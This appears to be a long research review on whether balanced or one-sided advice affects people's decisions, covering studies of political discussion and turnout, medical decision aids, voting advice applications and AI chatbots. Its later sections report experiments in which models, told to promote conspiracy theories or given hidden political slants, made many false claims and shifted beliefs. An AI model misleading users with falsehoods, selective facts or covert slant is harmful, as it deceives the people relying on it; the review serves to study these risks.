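Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Klofstad, Sokhey and McClurg (2013), in *Disagreeing about Disagreement*, examined whether different definitions of disagreement could explain the conflicting findings. Researchers can ask people how much they disagree with their discussion partners in general, or check whether the partners support different parties. These measures can easily give different results, because two Democrats may argue constantly about immigration while a Democrat and a Republican talk amicably about the local school.

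*The Virtue of Moderation* (Castro Herrero and Hopmann, 2017) summarizes earlier research as finding that general disagreement reduced participation more often than partisan disagreement did. This difference can't fully explain why Mutz's results differ from other researchers'. Her 1996 measure combined both kinds of disagreement, while her 1992 measure used only the discussion partners' choice of candidate, and she found a negative link with participation in both years.

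Nir (2011), in *Disagreement and opposition in social networks*, distinguished between hearing a mix of views and hearing only opposition to one's own, which bears more directly on balanced answers. Some researchers count a person as exposed to disagreement if the people around them hold competing views, while others count only opposition to the person's own view. A Labour voter who discusses politics with two Labour supporters and two Conservative supporters hears competing views and has some allies. If all four support the Conservatives, the voter faces opposition alone. Castro Herrero and Hopmann report that Nir found a mix of views was associated with more participation, and outright opposition with less.

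Castro Herrero and Hopmann looked for the same pattern in the news. They combined a survey of 27,079 people, taken just after the 2009 European Parliament elections in 27 countries, with an analysis of 48,983 news stories. They scored how far each person's opinion of the national government was from the average treatment of the government in the outlets that person followed, from 0 (complete agreement) to 2 (complete opposition).

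Reported turnout was highest at a score of 1.14. People near that score were about five percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no opposing news, and about three points more likely than people who saw only opposing news. Castro Herrero and Hopmann found a similar curve when they compared people's left-right position with that of each outlet's audience.

On the first scale, an outlet with evenly balanced coverage of the government is at a distance of 1 from every reader, whether or not they approve of the government. This puts balanced coverage very close to the point of highest turnout. By these figures, people who followed only opposing news were also slightly more likely to vote than people who saw none, so even that extreme doesn't look very harmful here.

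However, a reader can score near 1 either by following one balanced outlet or by combining a friendly outlet with a hostile one. In a further analysis, people who used moderately distant outlets were more likely to vote than those who offset a strongly opposed outlet with a friendly one. This suggests that adding a friendly outlet may not completely cancel the effect of an opposing one.

Although the survey was large, the curve was no longer statistically significant for one of the two measures when people who followed no news were left out. Part of the apparent benefit of moderate disagreement may therefore come from comparing people who encountered it with people who ignored politics altogether. Castro Herrero and Hopmann also review a 2011 American study with different results, in which Dilliplane found that opposing news delayed people's choice of candidate and reduced their campaign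 activity, but didn't change whether they voted from one election to the next.

### Experiments in households and with news articles

Researchers can't easily assign people new friends, but they can give one member of a household a reason to talk about politics. Foos and de Rooij (2017), in *All in the family*, did this in Britain in 2012. They randomly assigned one registered voter from each household to one of three groups. Labour Party volunteers tried to telephone two of the groups and urge them to vote, using a much more partisan message for one than for the other. The third group received no call.

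Foos and de Rooij then used public records to see whether the other people in the household had voted. The calls raised their turnout at least as much in households whose members supported rival parties as in those whose members supported the same party, and the published estimates are larger for the rival-party households. If people avoided political conflict at home, the effect should have been larger where everyone supported the same party. A more partisan message increased the effect, which suggests that people were arguing about it rather than just copying each other's habit of voting.

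Foos and de Rooij compare this to an episode of the American sitcom *All in the Family* in which Archie Bunker decides to vote so that he and his wife can cancel out the votes of his daughter and son-in-law. Foos and de Rooij couldn't tell whether residents voted for that reason or because someone at home had persuaded them.

This is stronger evidence than a survey because the calls were randomly assigned. But the households that supported rival parties weren't a random group. Couples who live happily with political differences may be unusually comfortable with argument, and a marriage can survive a row that would spoil relations with a colleague. The experiment makes it hard to believe that disagreement always puts people off voting, but it doesn't show whether it does so among acquaintances, who may have more to fear from a quarrel.

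News articles offer another way to study an opposing view separately from the person who holds it. Schneider and Weinmann (2021), in *In Need of the Devil's Advocate?*, ran an experiment in Germany after registering its design and hypotheses. They analysed responses from 725 people, each of whom read one short article with five arguments either for or against legalising marijuana or making public transport free. The researchers had asked for people's opinions beforehand, so they knew how strongly each article opposed its reader's view.

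The researchers expected people who read opposing articles to become more willing to discuss the topic with family, friends and colleagues, but they found no significant overall effect. Their analysis split the overall estimate, −0.042 for each step on the scale of disagreement, into two opposing parts. Opposing articles led people to reflect more, which helped them think of more arguments on both sides, and this was associated with a greater willingness to talk. That path contributed +0.026, while the remaining direct effect was −0.068.

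Schneider and Weinmann traced the negative part to how people judged the articles. Readers thought worse of an article the more it opposed their view, and the direct effect was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for these ratings. This looks more like irritation with an article they thought was bad than indecision from seeing too many sides. The explanation is tentative, though, because the researchers randomly assigned the articles but not the reflection or ratings that followed.

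The experiment also measured what people said they would do, and talking about public transport differs considerably from voting. More importantly, nobody read an article that gave both sides, which Schneider and Weinmann recommend adding in future studies. Their results concern what Nir calls opposition. A two-sided article would present what she calls competition, which was associated with more participation in her research.

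### The same survey twenty-four years later

In 2020 Mutz repeated her 1996 survey, asking the same questions in the same order and the same number of weeks before a presidential election. Mutz (2025), in *The persistence of cross-cutting discussion in a politicized public sphere*, reports that the average number of people Americans talked politics with rose from 1.66 to 2.01, and the share who could name no one fell from 24% to 13%. The 1996 interviews were all by telephone and some of the 2020 interviews were online, but the rise was even larger among people interviewed by telephone in 2020.

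Almost all of the growth came from partners who agreed with the respondent. The number of politically neutral partners fell, and the number of opposing partners hardly changed. Americans in 2020 were therefore about as likely as before to discuss politics with an opponent, despite the growing hostility between the parties, but they also heard much more agreement. Only 2% of the partners came from social media or elsewhere online.

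Mutz again scored each person's network by its balance of allies and opponents. In both 1996 and 2020, people whose networks leaned towards opponents were less likely to say that they would vote. The link was about equally strong in both years, and it remained when she controlled for network size and many other characteristics.

Mutz then counted like-minded, opposing and neutral discussion partners separately, which she had not done in her original analysis. People with more like-minded partners were more likely to vote. Those with more opposing partners were slightly less likely to vote, but this difference was not statistically significant. The same pattern appeared in other political activities in 2020. Mutz writes that by relying on a combined index she had "fundamentally overlooked the importance of like-minded political discussion".

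The index could be misleading. Suppose a person with no allies has a 60% chance of voting, each ally adds five percentage points, and opponents make no difference.

| Person | Allies | Opponents | Balance of the network | Chance of voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 | Mostly agreement | 70% |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | Even | 65% |
| Cara | 0 | 1 | Only opposition | 60% |

All three people have exactly one opponent, and Cara votes less often than Ana because nobody encourages her. The last two columns show turnout falling as the balance shifts towards opposition, so someone who looks only at them may wrongly conclude that opponents keep people at home.

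This changes the claim from "opposition demobilises" to "agreement mobilises". Showing voters the other side's case risks keeping some of them at home if the first claim is true, but under the second it should reduce participation little unless it takes the place of encouragement from allies. The new reading also fits the meta-analysis better because, if it is right, researchers who measured contact with opponents would often find no effect on participation.

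The case against the old claim is incomplete. A statistically insignificant result doesn't show that opponents have no effect, and people have far fewer opponents than allies in their networks, which makes any effect harder to detect. Mutz's estimates also hold network size constant. In a network of fixed size, each added ally replaces a neutral partner or an opponent, so the benefit of gaining an ally can't be fully separated from the effect of losing the person replaced.

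### The trade-off after the correction

Like-minded conversation also mattered for tolerance. Political tolerance fell by about 9% between the two surveys, although contact with opponents hadn't declined. When Mutz counted allies and opponents separately, people who talked with many allies tended to be less tolerant, while the number of opponents predicted tolerance less well. So if two people each talk to one opponent, the one who also talks to two allies may be less tolerant than the one who talks to none.

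People's knowledge of political arguments had also become more lopsided. In 2020 they could give many more reasons for their own positions than in 1996, but hardly any more for opposing ones, so the gap more than doubled. It was widest among people whose networks consisted mainly of political allies, and it had become more strongly linked to the makeup of a person's network.

The trade-off between deliberation and participation therefore remains, though in a different form. People who talk about politics with allies tend to vote more, be less tolerant, and know more reasons for their own side than for the other. Mutz no longer expects much from campaigns to get Americans talking across party lines, because most people dislike such conversations and have them largely by accident. She thinks it might be easier to reduce political talk among people who already agree, for instance by shortening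 election campaigns. She also suggests that compulsory voting could ease the trade-off, since turnout would then depend less on anger at the other side.

Castro Herrero and Hopmann are more optimistic. In their European data, people who encountered a moderate amount of opposing news were more likely to vote than people who encountered none, so they see no necessary conflict between hearing the other side and taking part. The two positions are easier to reconcile if conversation and news affect participation differently. An ally can ask whether someone has voted yet, which a news outlet can't do in the same way. A balanced report may therefore inform people without discouraging them, but still do little to get them to vote.

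### Why the surveys do not settle the cause

Each of Mutz's surveys recorded people's discussion partners and political plans at a single moment, so the surveys can't rule out that people who were eager to vote sought out others who shared their enthusiasm. This explanation is harder to dismiss for the 2025 results than for the 2002 ones. It is hard to see why planning to vote would drive away opponents, but people who are excited about an election will talk about it more, and they will probably choose friends who are excited about the same candidate.

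Strong feelings could also lead people both to participate and to talk with those who agree with them, since someone who detests the other party has a reason to vote and a reason to complain about that party to sympathetic friends. Mutz's 2002 study controlled for the strength of people's party loyalties, but a choice between "strong" and "weak" only roughly measures how much a person cares. She acknowledges that the 2025 study didn't include experiments to establish the direction of cause, but says its main implication doesn't depend on it. If tolerance and enthusiasm rarely occur together, a democracy has to balance them whatever the reason.

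Between 1996 and 2020, agreement increased, turnout rose from 52% to just over 66%, and tolerance declined, which matches her theory. But this compares only two elections, and hostility between the parties also grew over that period. That could have raised turnout and reduced tolerance even if nobody had changed whom they talked to.

Better evidence would come from a change in people's surroundings that they hadn't chosen. Castro Herrero and Hopmann describe one such change, the arrival of the conservative channel Fox News on local cable networks in the United States. DellaVigna and Kaplan found in 2007 that turnout rose where the channel became available, especially in Democratic areas, and attributed the rise at least partly to conservative voters there. These voters had gained a source that agreed with them while living among people who didn't. If Mutz's new reading is right, agreement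 mobilises people in that situation. But the broadcasts also reached liberals in the same areas, and some of them may have voted because they couldn't stand what they heard.

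## What balanced advice does to a user's decision

The people in Mutz's surveys had to go on living and working with those they disagreed with. Users of an AI advisor are in a different position, so her findings may not apply to them. Nobody seems to have compared the two situations directly, so we can only infer what her work implies for AI.

With an AI assistant, the fear of upsetting someone by taking sides should largely disappear, because a user can reject everything it writes without losing a friend. People who avoid conflict may even find an assistant the easiest place to hear the other side's case. They could still feel some pressure later, for instance if they repeat that case at a family dinner.

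A both-sides answer from an AI could still leave users ambivalent, because ambivalence requires only strong reasons on both sides, and an assistant can supply more of those than most friends can. But Mutz found the link between disagreement and ambivalence mainly among people who avoid conflict, so perhaps arguments leave people torn mostly when they come from someone whose approval matters to them. In that case, a both-sides answer would leave fewer people undecided than a politically divided family would.

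Mutz's later work suggests that like-minded friends get people to vote, which an assistant that takes no side doesn't do. That would lower participation only if people talked to the assistant instead of their friends, and most seem to use it for other things. In the conversations that *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined, information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5% of users' political requests.

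An assistant that takes a side can mobilise people. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models urge some of them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political, the persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. Most of the effect came from people who already supported the cause, so the AI acted much like the allies Mutz describes.

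A neutral assistant doesn't have this effect, but the experiment doesn't show that it discourages people. No participant received a both-sides answer, and the control group had no political conversation.

The second study also compared eight ways of persuading people to act. Giving people information about the issue worked least well, though it still raised petition signing by 16.2 points. Helping them form a concrete plan to act raised it by 21.2 points. An assistant could similarly help users plan to vote, without favouring a candidate, by asking when they will go and how they will get there. Hackenburg and colleagues used planning only to promote particular petitions, so neutral planning help might work less well.

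### Medical decision aids

Doctors have given patients balanced advice for decades. A patient decision aid, often a booklet, video or website, describes the options for a treatment or test, with the benefits and harms of each, and helps patients work out which of these matter most to them.

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has pooled the trials of these aids several times. The latest edition, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions, including cancer screening and joint replacement. Its summary gives no figure for how many people remained undecided, so the figure in the last row of the table comes from the previous edition (2017).

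| Outcome | People given a decision aid, compared with usual care | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 107 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 94% more likely | 25 |
| Feeling uninformed, out of 100 | 10.0 points lower | 58 |
| Feeling unclear about own values, out of 100 | 7.9 points lower | 55 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 28% less likely | 21 |
| Informed choice that fits own values | 75% more likely | 21 |
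| Regret about the decision | No clear difference | 22 |
| Still undecided (2017) | 36% less likely | 22 |

If 25 in every 100 patients were undecided under usual care, the last row implies that about 16 would be undecided after using an aid. In one thyroid cancer trial, 21.6% of patients under usual care didn't know whether they wanted radioactive iodine treatment, compared with 10.8% of those who used an aid.

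The rows on feeling uninformed and unclear come from the Decisional Conflict Scale, which runs from 0 (no conflict) to 100 (extreme conflict). People who score 25 or lower tend to follow through on their decisions, while those who score above 38 tend to delay. In the 2017 edition, decision aids lowered the overall score by 7.2 points, more than half the gap between those two thresholds.

These results count against the fear that people will fail to decide when someone lays out their options evenly. But a decision aid does more than a both-sides answer such as "some doctors favour surgery and others favour exercise". It gives evidence on the benefits and harms of each option, often with numbers, and helps patients apply that evidence to what they care about.

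The trials also compared decision aids with usual care, which could mean general information, a leaflet on another subject or nothing. They show that a balanced account is better than very little information, but they don't compare it with a recommendation. After reading the aid, many patients could also ask a doctor what to do.

### When patients choose to do less

Some patients who used decision aids chose less treatment or testing. In the 2017 edition, patients who used an aid were 12% less likely to have a PSA test, a blood test used to screen for prostate cancer. They were also 14% less likely to choose major elective surgery, a result on the edge of statistical significance. In one trial with emergency patients who had chest pain, 58% of those given an aid had a cardiac stress test, compared with 77% of those not given one.

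Only eight of the 105 trials in the 2017 edition used a better measure than the number of procedures. They counted a choice as good if the patient had scored above the midpoint on a knowledge test and had then chosen in line with their own attitudes. By this standard, a man who understands the PSA test, dislikes the risk of unnecessary treatment and declines the test has made a good decision. Such decisions were more common with the aids in these trials, so some of the patients who declined procedures probably had good reasons. A hospital that counted only procedures might miss this and conclude that the aids had discouraged people from looking after their health.

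The aids did not always lead people to do less. They increased hepatitis B vaccination in one trial and the use of medicines to prevent heart disease in another. They made no difference to choices about vaccines for flu or measles, mumps and rubella.

The benefits also vary by decision. *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice*, a separate review, found a possible gain in knowledge and a small drop in decisional conflict, but no apparent effect on whether men had the test or discussed it with their doctors. An AI developer can't assume that a balanced answer will help with every medical question just because decision aids help on average.

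### Voting advice applications

Voting advice applications are a political counterpart to decision aids. Users mark how far they agree with each of a series of policy statements, and the website or app shows how closely their answers match each party's positions. Voters used the Dutch tool Stemwijzer 6.8 million times at the 2017 election, when the country had 12.9 million eligible voters.

Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz's *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications* pools 22 studies with 73,673 participants in nine countries. It reports odds ratios, which compare the odds of voting among users with the odds among non-users, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

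| Outcome | All studies (95% interval) | Randomised experiments only (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Voting in the election | 1.87 (1.50 to 2.33) | 1.24 (0.90 to 1.72) |
| Changing one's choice of party | 1.44 (1.16 to 1.78) | 1.04 (0.87 to 1.25) |

If 70% of non-users vote, an odds ratio of 1.87 means that 81% of users vote. The experimental estimate of 1.24 would imply 74%, with an interval from 68% to 80%.

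The estimates differ because most of the studies compared people who had used a tool with people who hadn't. Someone who looks up party positions before an election is probably interested in politics and likely to vote anyway. Suppose there are equal numbers of interested and uninterested people, and that 90% of the interested and 60% of the uninterested vote, whether or not they use a tool. If half of the interested people and a tenth of the uninterested ones try it, 85% of users will vote, compared with 71% of non-users. The tool will seem to have raised turnout by 14 points even though it had no effect on whether anyone voted.

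Researchers can reduce this error by comparing users with non-users of similar age, education and political interest, but they can't match people on traits they didn't record. Random assignment solves the problem because it makes interested people equally likely to be in either group.

The experiments also have weaknesses. Researchers usually can't make people use a tool or stop them from finding it, so they often randomise who is invited to use it. Some people ignore the invitation, and some in the control group use the tool anyway, which shrinks the difference between the groups. There are also only five experimental estimates for each outcome. The experiments therefore don't rule out a modest increase in turnout.

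Swiss cantons introduced the voting tool smartvote at different times, which gave researchers another way around self-selection. Benesch, Heim and colleagues used these dates to estimate the tool's effects in *Do Voting Advice Applications Change Political Behavior?* They found no effect on turnout, but voters split their ballots more often, choosing individual candidates instead of accepting a party's list. An earlier study that matched users with similar non-users had estimated that smartvote raised Swiss turnout by about 1.2 percentage points in 2007. Benesch and colleagues did not need to match people this way, but a canton's turnout includes people who never opened the tool, so a small effect on users would be hard to detect.

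None of this suggests that comparing parties evenly keeps voters at home. But a voting advice application treats the parties alike and then tells each user which one fits their views best, without having to reveal what its developers think. A both-sides answer leaves out this match, and the studies can't show how much of the tools' effect depends on it.

AI assistants could combine this kind of matching with conversation. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) describes a prototype voting advice chatbot. Users largely agreed that they had gained a better understanding of the political landscape, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. People who liked AI and frequently used it reported larger gains. They may have learned more, or just rated the chatbot more generously.

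### What people learn from a chatbot about politics

Stronger evidence on knowledge comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials with 2,858 British participants. In the main trial, 1,147 people rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. They then researched two of these topics with either a chatbot or a search engine and rated the statements again.

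After researching a topic, both groups believed the true statements about it more and the false ones less. The changes were small, at most about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale. Chatbot users spent about 18 minutes on their research and search users about 20.

The UK AI Security Institute writes in a summary of the work that knowledge increased "to almost exactly the same extent" in the chatbot and search groups. The averages support that, and the trial detected no difference between the groups, but it wasn't precise enough to show that the two methods were equivalent. Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any difference smaller than 0.05 in their statistical model as negligible. Their estimate was 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Showing equivalence would have required the whole interval to lie within the negligible range, but it extends beyond that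 range on both sides and allows a difference up to half as large as the average benefit of doing the research (0.26).

The chatbots in the main trial ran on their ordinary settings, without instructions to give both sides equal space. The trial compares AI with search, so it can't show whether a both-sides answer informs people better or worse than another kind of answer. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) analysed 397 political conversations with a chatbot and measured changes in people's knowledge and confidence in their understanding, but these aren't decisions either.

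Luettgau and colleagues asked about voting in a separate survey, just after the British general election of July 2024. Among people who had used chatbots for political information, 60% said this hadn't affected their intention to vote. Of the rest, 79% said it had encouraged them to vote, so about 32% of all these users felt encouraged and 8% discouraged.

People are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise, so that result is less reassuring than it looks. Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz excluded similar self-reports about voting advice applications from their analysis because they lacked a meaningful comparison. The survey also doesn't show whether the chatbots had given both sides.

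How much people learn from an AI is an unreliable guide to what they will do. In their first study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 15 combinations of AI model and conversation style. The combinations that people said taught them the most were no better at getting them to sign (a correlation of −0.15, statistically indistinguishable from zero). Fifteen combinations are too few to rule out a moderate link. Still, a developer who finds that balanced answers leave users better informed doesn't yet know whether those users will vote or book an appointment.

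### A trial of both-sides answers

No published trial appears to have given people both-sides answers from an AI and then measured whether they voted, made a decision or gave up on one. The closest is part of a larger field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Some participants discussed social media with a chatbot that favoured it, and others with a chatbot that weighed its pros and cons. The researchers used the balanced version as a baseline for persuasion and measured attitudes to social media, not whether anyone used it more or less.

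Their main experiment is a good model for the missing trial. The researchers built their own assistant and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the assistant, and the social media test took place during that time. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for another eight weeks.

A trial of both-sides answers could recruit voters in the same way before an election with a contested ballot measure, and assign them at random to four groups:

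- One group gets both sides at equal length, with no verdict.
- Another gets the same arguments, a statement of where the evidence points on factual matters, and an explanation of which priorities favour a yes and which favour a no.
- A third gets a calibrated position with reasons.
- The control group talks to the assistant about something non-political.

Without the control group, researchers who saw higher turnout after a calibrated position than after a both-sides answer couldn't tell whether the position had mobilised people or the both-sides answer had discouraged them.

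Official records would show who voted, even among people who skipped the final survey. Because ballots are secret, participants would have to report whether they voted on the measure or left it blank. The researchers should also measure ambivalence before and after the conversation, and record beforehand how much each person avoids conflict. If Mutz's results carry over to AI, even though users have no relationship with it to protect, any drop in turnout should be largest among people who avoid conflict.

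Such a trial would have to be large. If 60% of the control group vote, researchers need about 9,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points at the usual significance level. They could use fewer people if they used voting history to predict who would vote anyway.

The study would need many more participants if they rarely raised the subject. Only about 0.7% of conversations on the platform that Velez and colleagues built concerned the 2026 midterm elections. If 60% of each group discussed the measure and turnout among those people changed by two points, the average change across the whole group would be 1.2 points, and the number needed would rise to about 26,000 per group. Paying everyone to ask the assistant about the measure would be cheaper, but it would make the conversations less natural.

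A similar trial could study private decisions, such as whether to get an overdue cancer screening. Researchers could check months later who had been screened, who had declined and who was still putting it off. They would also have to ask this last group why, because some people have good reasons to wait.

### When an undecided user is right to wait

Suppose a woman with a worn knee asks an AI advisor whether to have it replaced. The operation can't be undone. Exercises might relieve the pain, and she will know within three months whether they have. The table gives invented scores out of 10 for how well each plan turns out, assuming the exercises have a 50% chance of working.

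| Plan | If the exercises would work | If they would fail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the knee now | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Exercise and rule out surgery | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Exercise for three months, then decide | 8 | 5.5 | 6.75 |

If she has to commit today, surgery and exercise score the same. Trying the exercises first is better than committing to either, because she keeps the benefit if they work and can still have the operation if they don't. If she does need the operation, this plan loses half a point for three more months of pain. In this example, it remains the best plan as long as the deduction for the delay is less than two points.

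A survey taken the day after the user spoke to the assistant would record her as undecided about surgery, even though she has chosen the best plan available. A researcher who treated every undecided user as a failure would count this against the advisor. An advisor that had talked her into immediate surgery would have scored higher, even though the outcome would have been worse for her.

She gains by waiting because she will learn something that could decide the choice, and because the delay does little harm. Closeness alone wouldn't justify waiting, so if two options seem equally good and she isn't likely to learn more, she might as well pick one. Elections also impose a deadline. A voter who is still undecided about a ballot measure the week before can reasonably read more about it, but once the polls close, indecision has the same effect as abstaining.

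A parent who puts off a measles vaccination because an assistant presented its safety as an open debate is in a much worse position than the woman with the knee. The evidence strongly supports the vaccine's safety, the parent isn't waiting for any particular result, and the child can catch measles in the meantime. Both would tick "undecided" on a questionnaire, but asking what they are waiting for and when they expect to know would distinguish them.

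An AI advisor can supply that information itself. If a both-sides answer about the knee says only that some patients do well with surgery and others with exercise, the woman might put off the decision for years without trying either. If the assistant adds that three months of exercise is an easy way to find out which kind of patient she is, she will still be undecided about surgery, but she will know what to do next.

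## What happens when an AI takes a position

An assistant could help the hesitant parent by saying plainly that the measles vaccine is safe, but only if the parent believed it. If the assistant said something false just as plainly, the parents who trusted it most would be harmed most. Researchers have studied AI systems' influence on people far more thoroughly than how often the systems' stated views are right.

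### How far a conversation moves beliefs

The best-known evidence comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which people who believed a conspiracy theory talked with GPT-4 Turbo. The model presented evidence against each person's own version of the theory, while a control group talked with it about something unrelated. The conversations reduced belief by about 20%, so someone who had been 80% sure would end up about 64% sure. The effect lasted at least two months and appeared even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

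The published figures later needed correcting. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released a corrected dataset with 2,044 people in the main analyses, and the reduction is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

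Follow-up studies suggest that the evidence produces most of the effect. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, and the effect held in most of them. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, it also held when participants thought the AI was human. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, reports that the method has worked on antisemitic conspiracy theories. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) reports that it has also worked on theories about recent events that had not yet had time to spread.

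A verdict is less persuasive without the evidence. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. Some had a conversation in which an AI checked their specific claim, and others just read a statement that the claim was wrong. The conversations reduced confidence in the claim more than the statement did. An assistant that only replies "Almost certainly not" may therefore do little to change a sceptical user's mind.

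### The same method works for false claims

These results are less reassuring because bad arguments can also persuade people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a model told to argue either for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true. The table shows how far average belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100.

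| Model and instructions | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

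In every row except the third, the researchers had allowed the models to lie. With that permission, GPT-4o promoted the theories about as effectively as it debunked them. Participants rated the two versions of the model as about equally unbiased, so they had little sense of which one was misleading them.

Telling the AI to be accurate cut the effect of promoting a theory by roughly two-thirds and left the effect of debunking one almost unchanged. GPT-4o failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to do so accurately. Often it started listing true facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Even without the accuracy instruction, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

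So taking a position does favour the truth, provided that the model is required to be accurate. Even then, GPT-4o could mislead people with accurate statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Among the conversations in which it promoted a belief under an accuracy constraint, the quarter rated most factual still raised that belief by about five points. Checking an answer sentence by sentence would miss this, just as it would miss false balance.

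The Brier calculations assumed that a reader who hears "95%" believes it. In the first of these experiments, however, a whole conversation with a model that was trying to debunk the claims lowered people's average belief in them only from 55% to about 43%. That is still much too high for claims that are nearly all false.

What people were willing to write in public shifted more clearly toward the truth. In the last experiment, participants drafted a social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. After promotion, it rose by at most 8.8 points, and the increase was not statistically significant for any model.

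### Persuasion and accuracy

An AI that takes a position can also change people's political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

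Tailoring messages to the individual, the focus of much public worry about AI persuasion, added less than one percentage point to their effect. Telling the model to give facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

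The trouble is that the extra claims were less often true. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The table shows four other changes. The two that increased persuasion also reduced accuracy:

| Change to the model | Persuasion, in points | Share of claims that were accurate, in points |
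|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing, at each turn, the draft reply predicted to persuade most (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training open models on conversations that had persuaded people | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Telling a large open model to make information up | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

The last row helps to explain the pattern. The model told to invent falsehoods did no better, which suggests that falsehoods are not persuasive in themselves. The number of inaccurate claims also had no positive link with persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). A model pushed to produce more facts probably runs out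 of accurate ones and starts producing inaccurate ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated what would happen if someone combined all the most persuasive settings. Opinions would move by about 16 points, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. The model would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them, or between six and seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the study's average conversation.

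In the third row of the table, accuracy rose and persuasion didn't fall, so the trade-off between the two isn't inevitable. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for changing minds, because that reward doesn't depend on whether the model's claims are true.

Support for candidates has been harder to shift than opinions on policy. Before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations moved support by two or three points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the shift remained a month later. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Harris model moved almost four points towards her, while Harris supporters who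 talked with the pro-Trump model moved a little over two points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were around ten points.

Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so telling users that an answer is one-sided doesn't cancel its influence. But they had also agreed to a political conversation, which most users of an assistant never ask for, so the effect may be much smaller in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues gave voters an assistant to use as they liked and found that eight weeks of hidden persuasion had little effect on their political views.

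### A model that gives its view without trying to persuade

Researchers gave each of these models a conclusion to defend. An advisor with a calibrated position is supposed to start from the evidence instead, acknowledge what counts against its view, and stop once it has shared what it knows. The persuasion experiments are a good guide to what happens when someone misuses a model or trains it badly. They probably overstate how strongly an honest view would influence people, and they don't measure how accurate that view would be.

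In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher and colleagues gave models a hidden liberal or conservative slant, or none, and let 299 Democrats and Republicans talk with them freely. Participants formed opinions on unfamiliar political topics in one task and made political decisions in another. Those who used a slanted model moved towards its slant, even when it opposed their own party's. People who knew more about AI were slightly less affected. As PsyPost points out in *Just a few chats with a biased AI*, the experiment measured only immediate effects after a limited number of messages.

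*Hidden Persuaders* (2024) studied American voters who discussed the 2024 candidates with models. The models' answers already leaned towards Joe Biden, although nobody had added a slant or asked them to persuade. Among neutral voters, those who received answers more favourable to Biden also leaned more towards him. This is only a correlation. Voters who were warming to Biden may have asked friendlier questions and so received more favourable answers, which could explain part of it.

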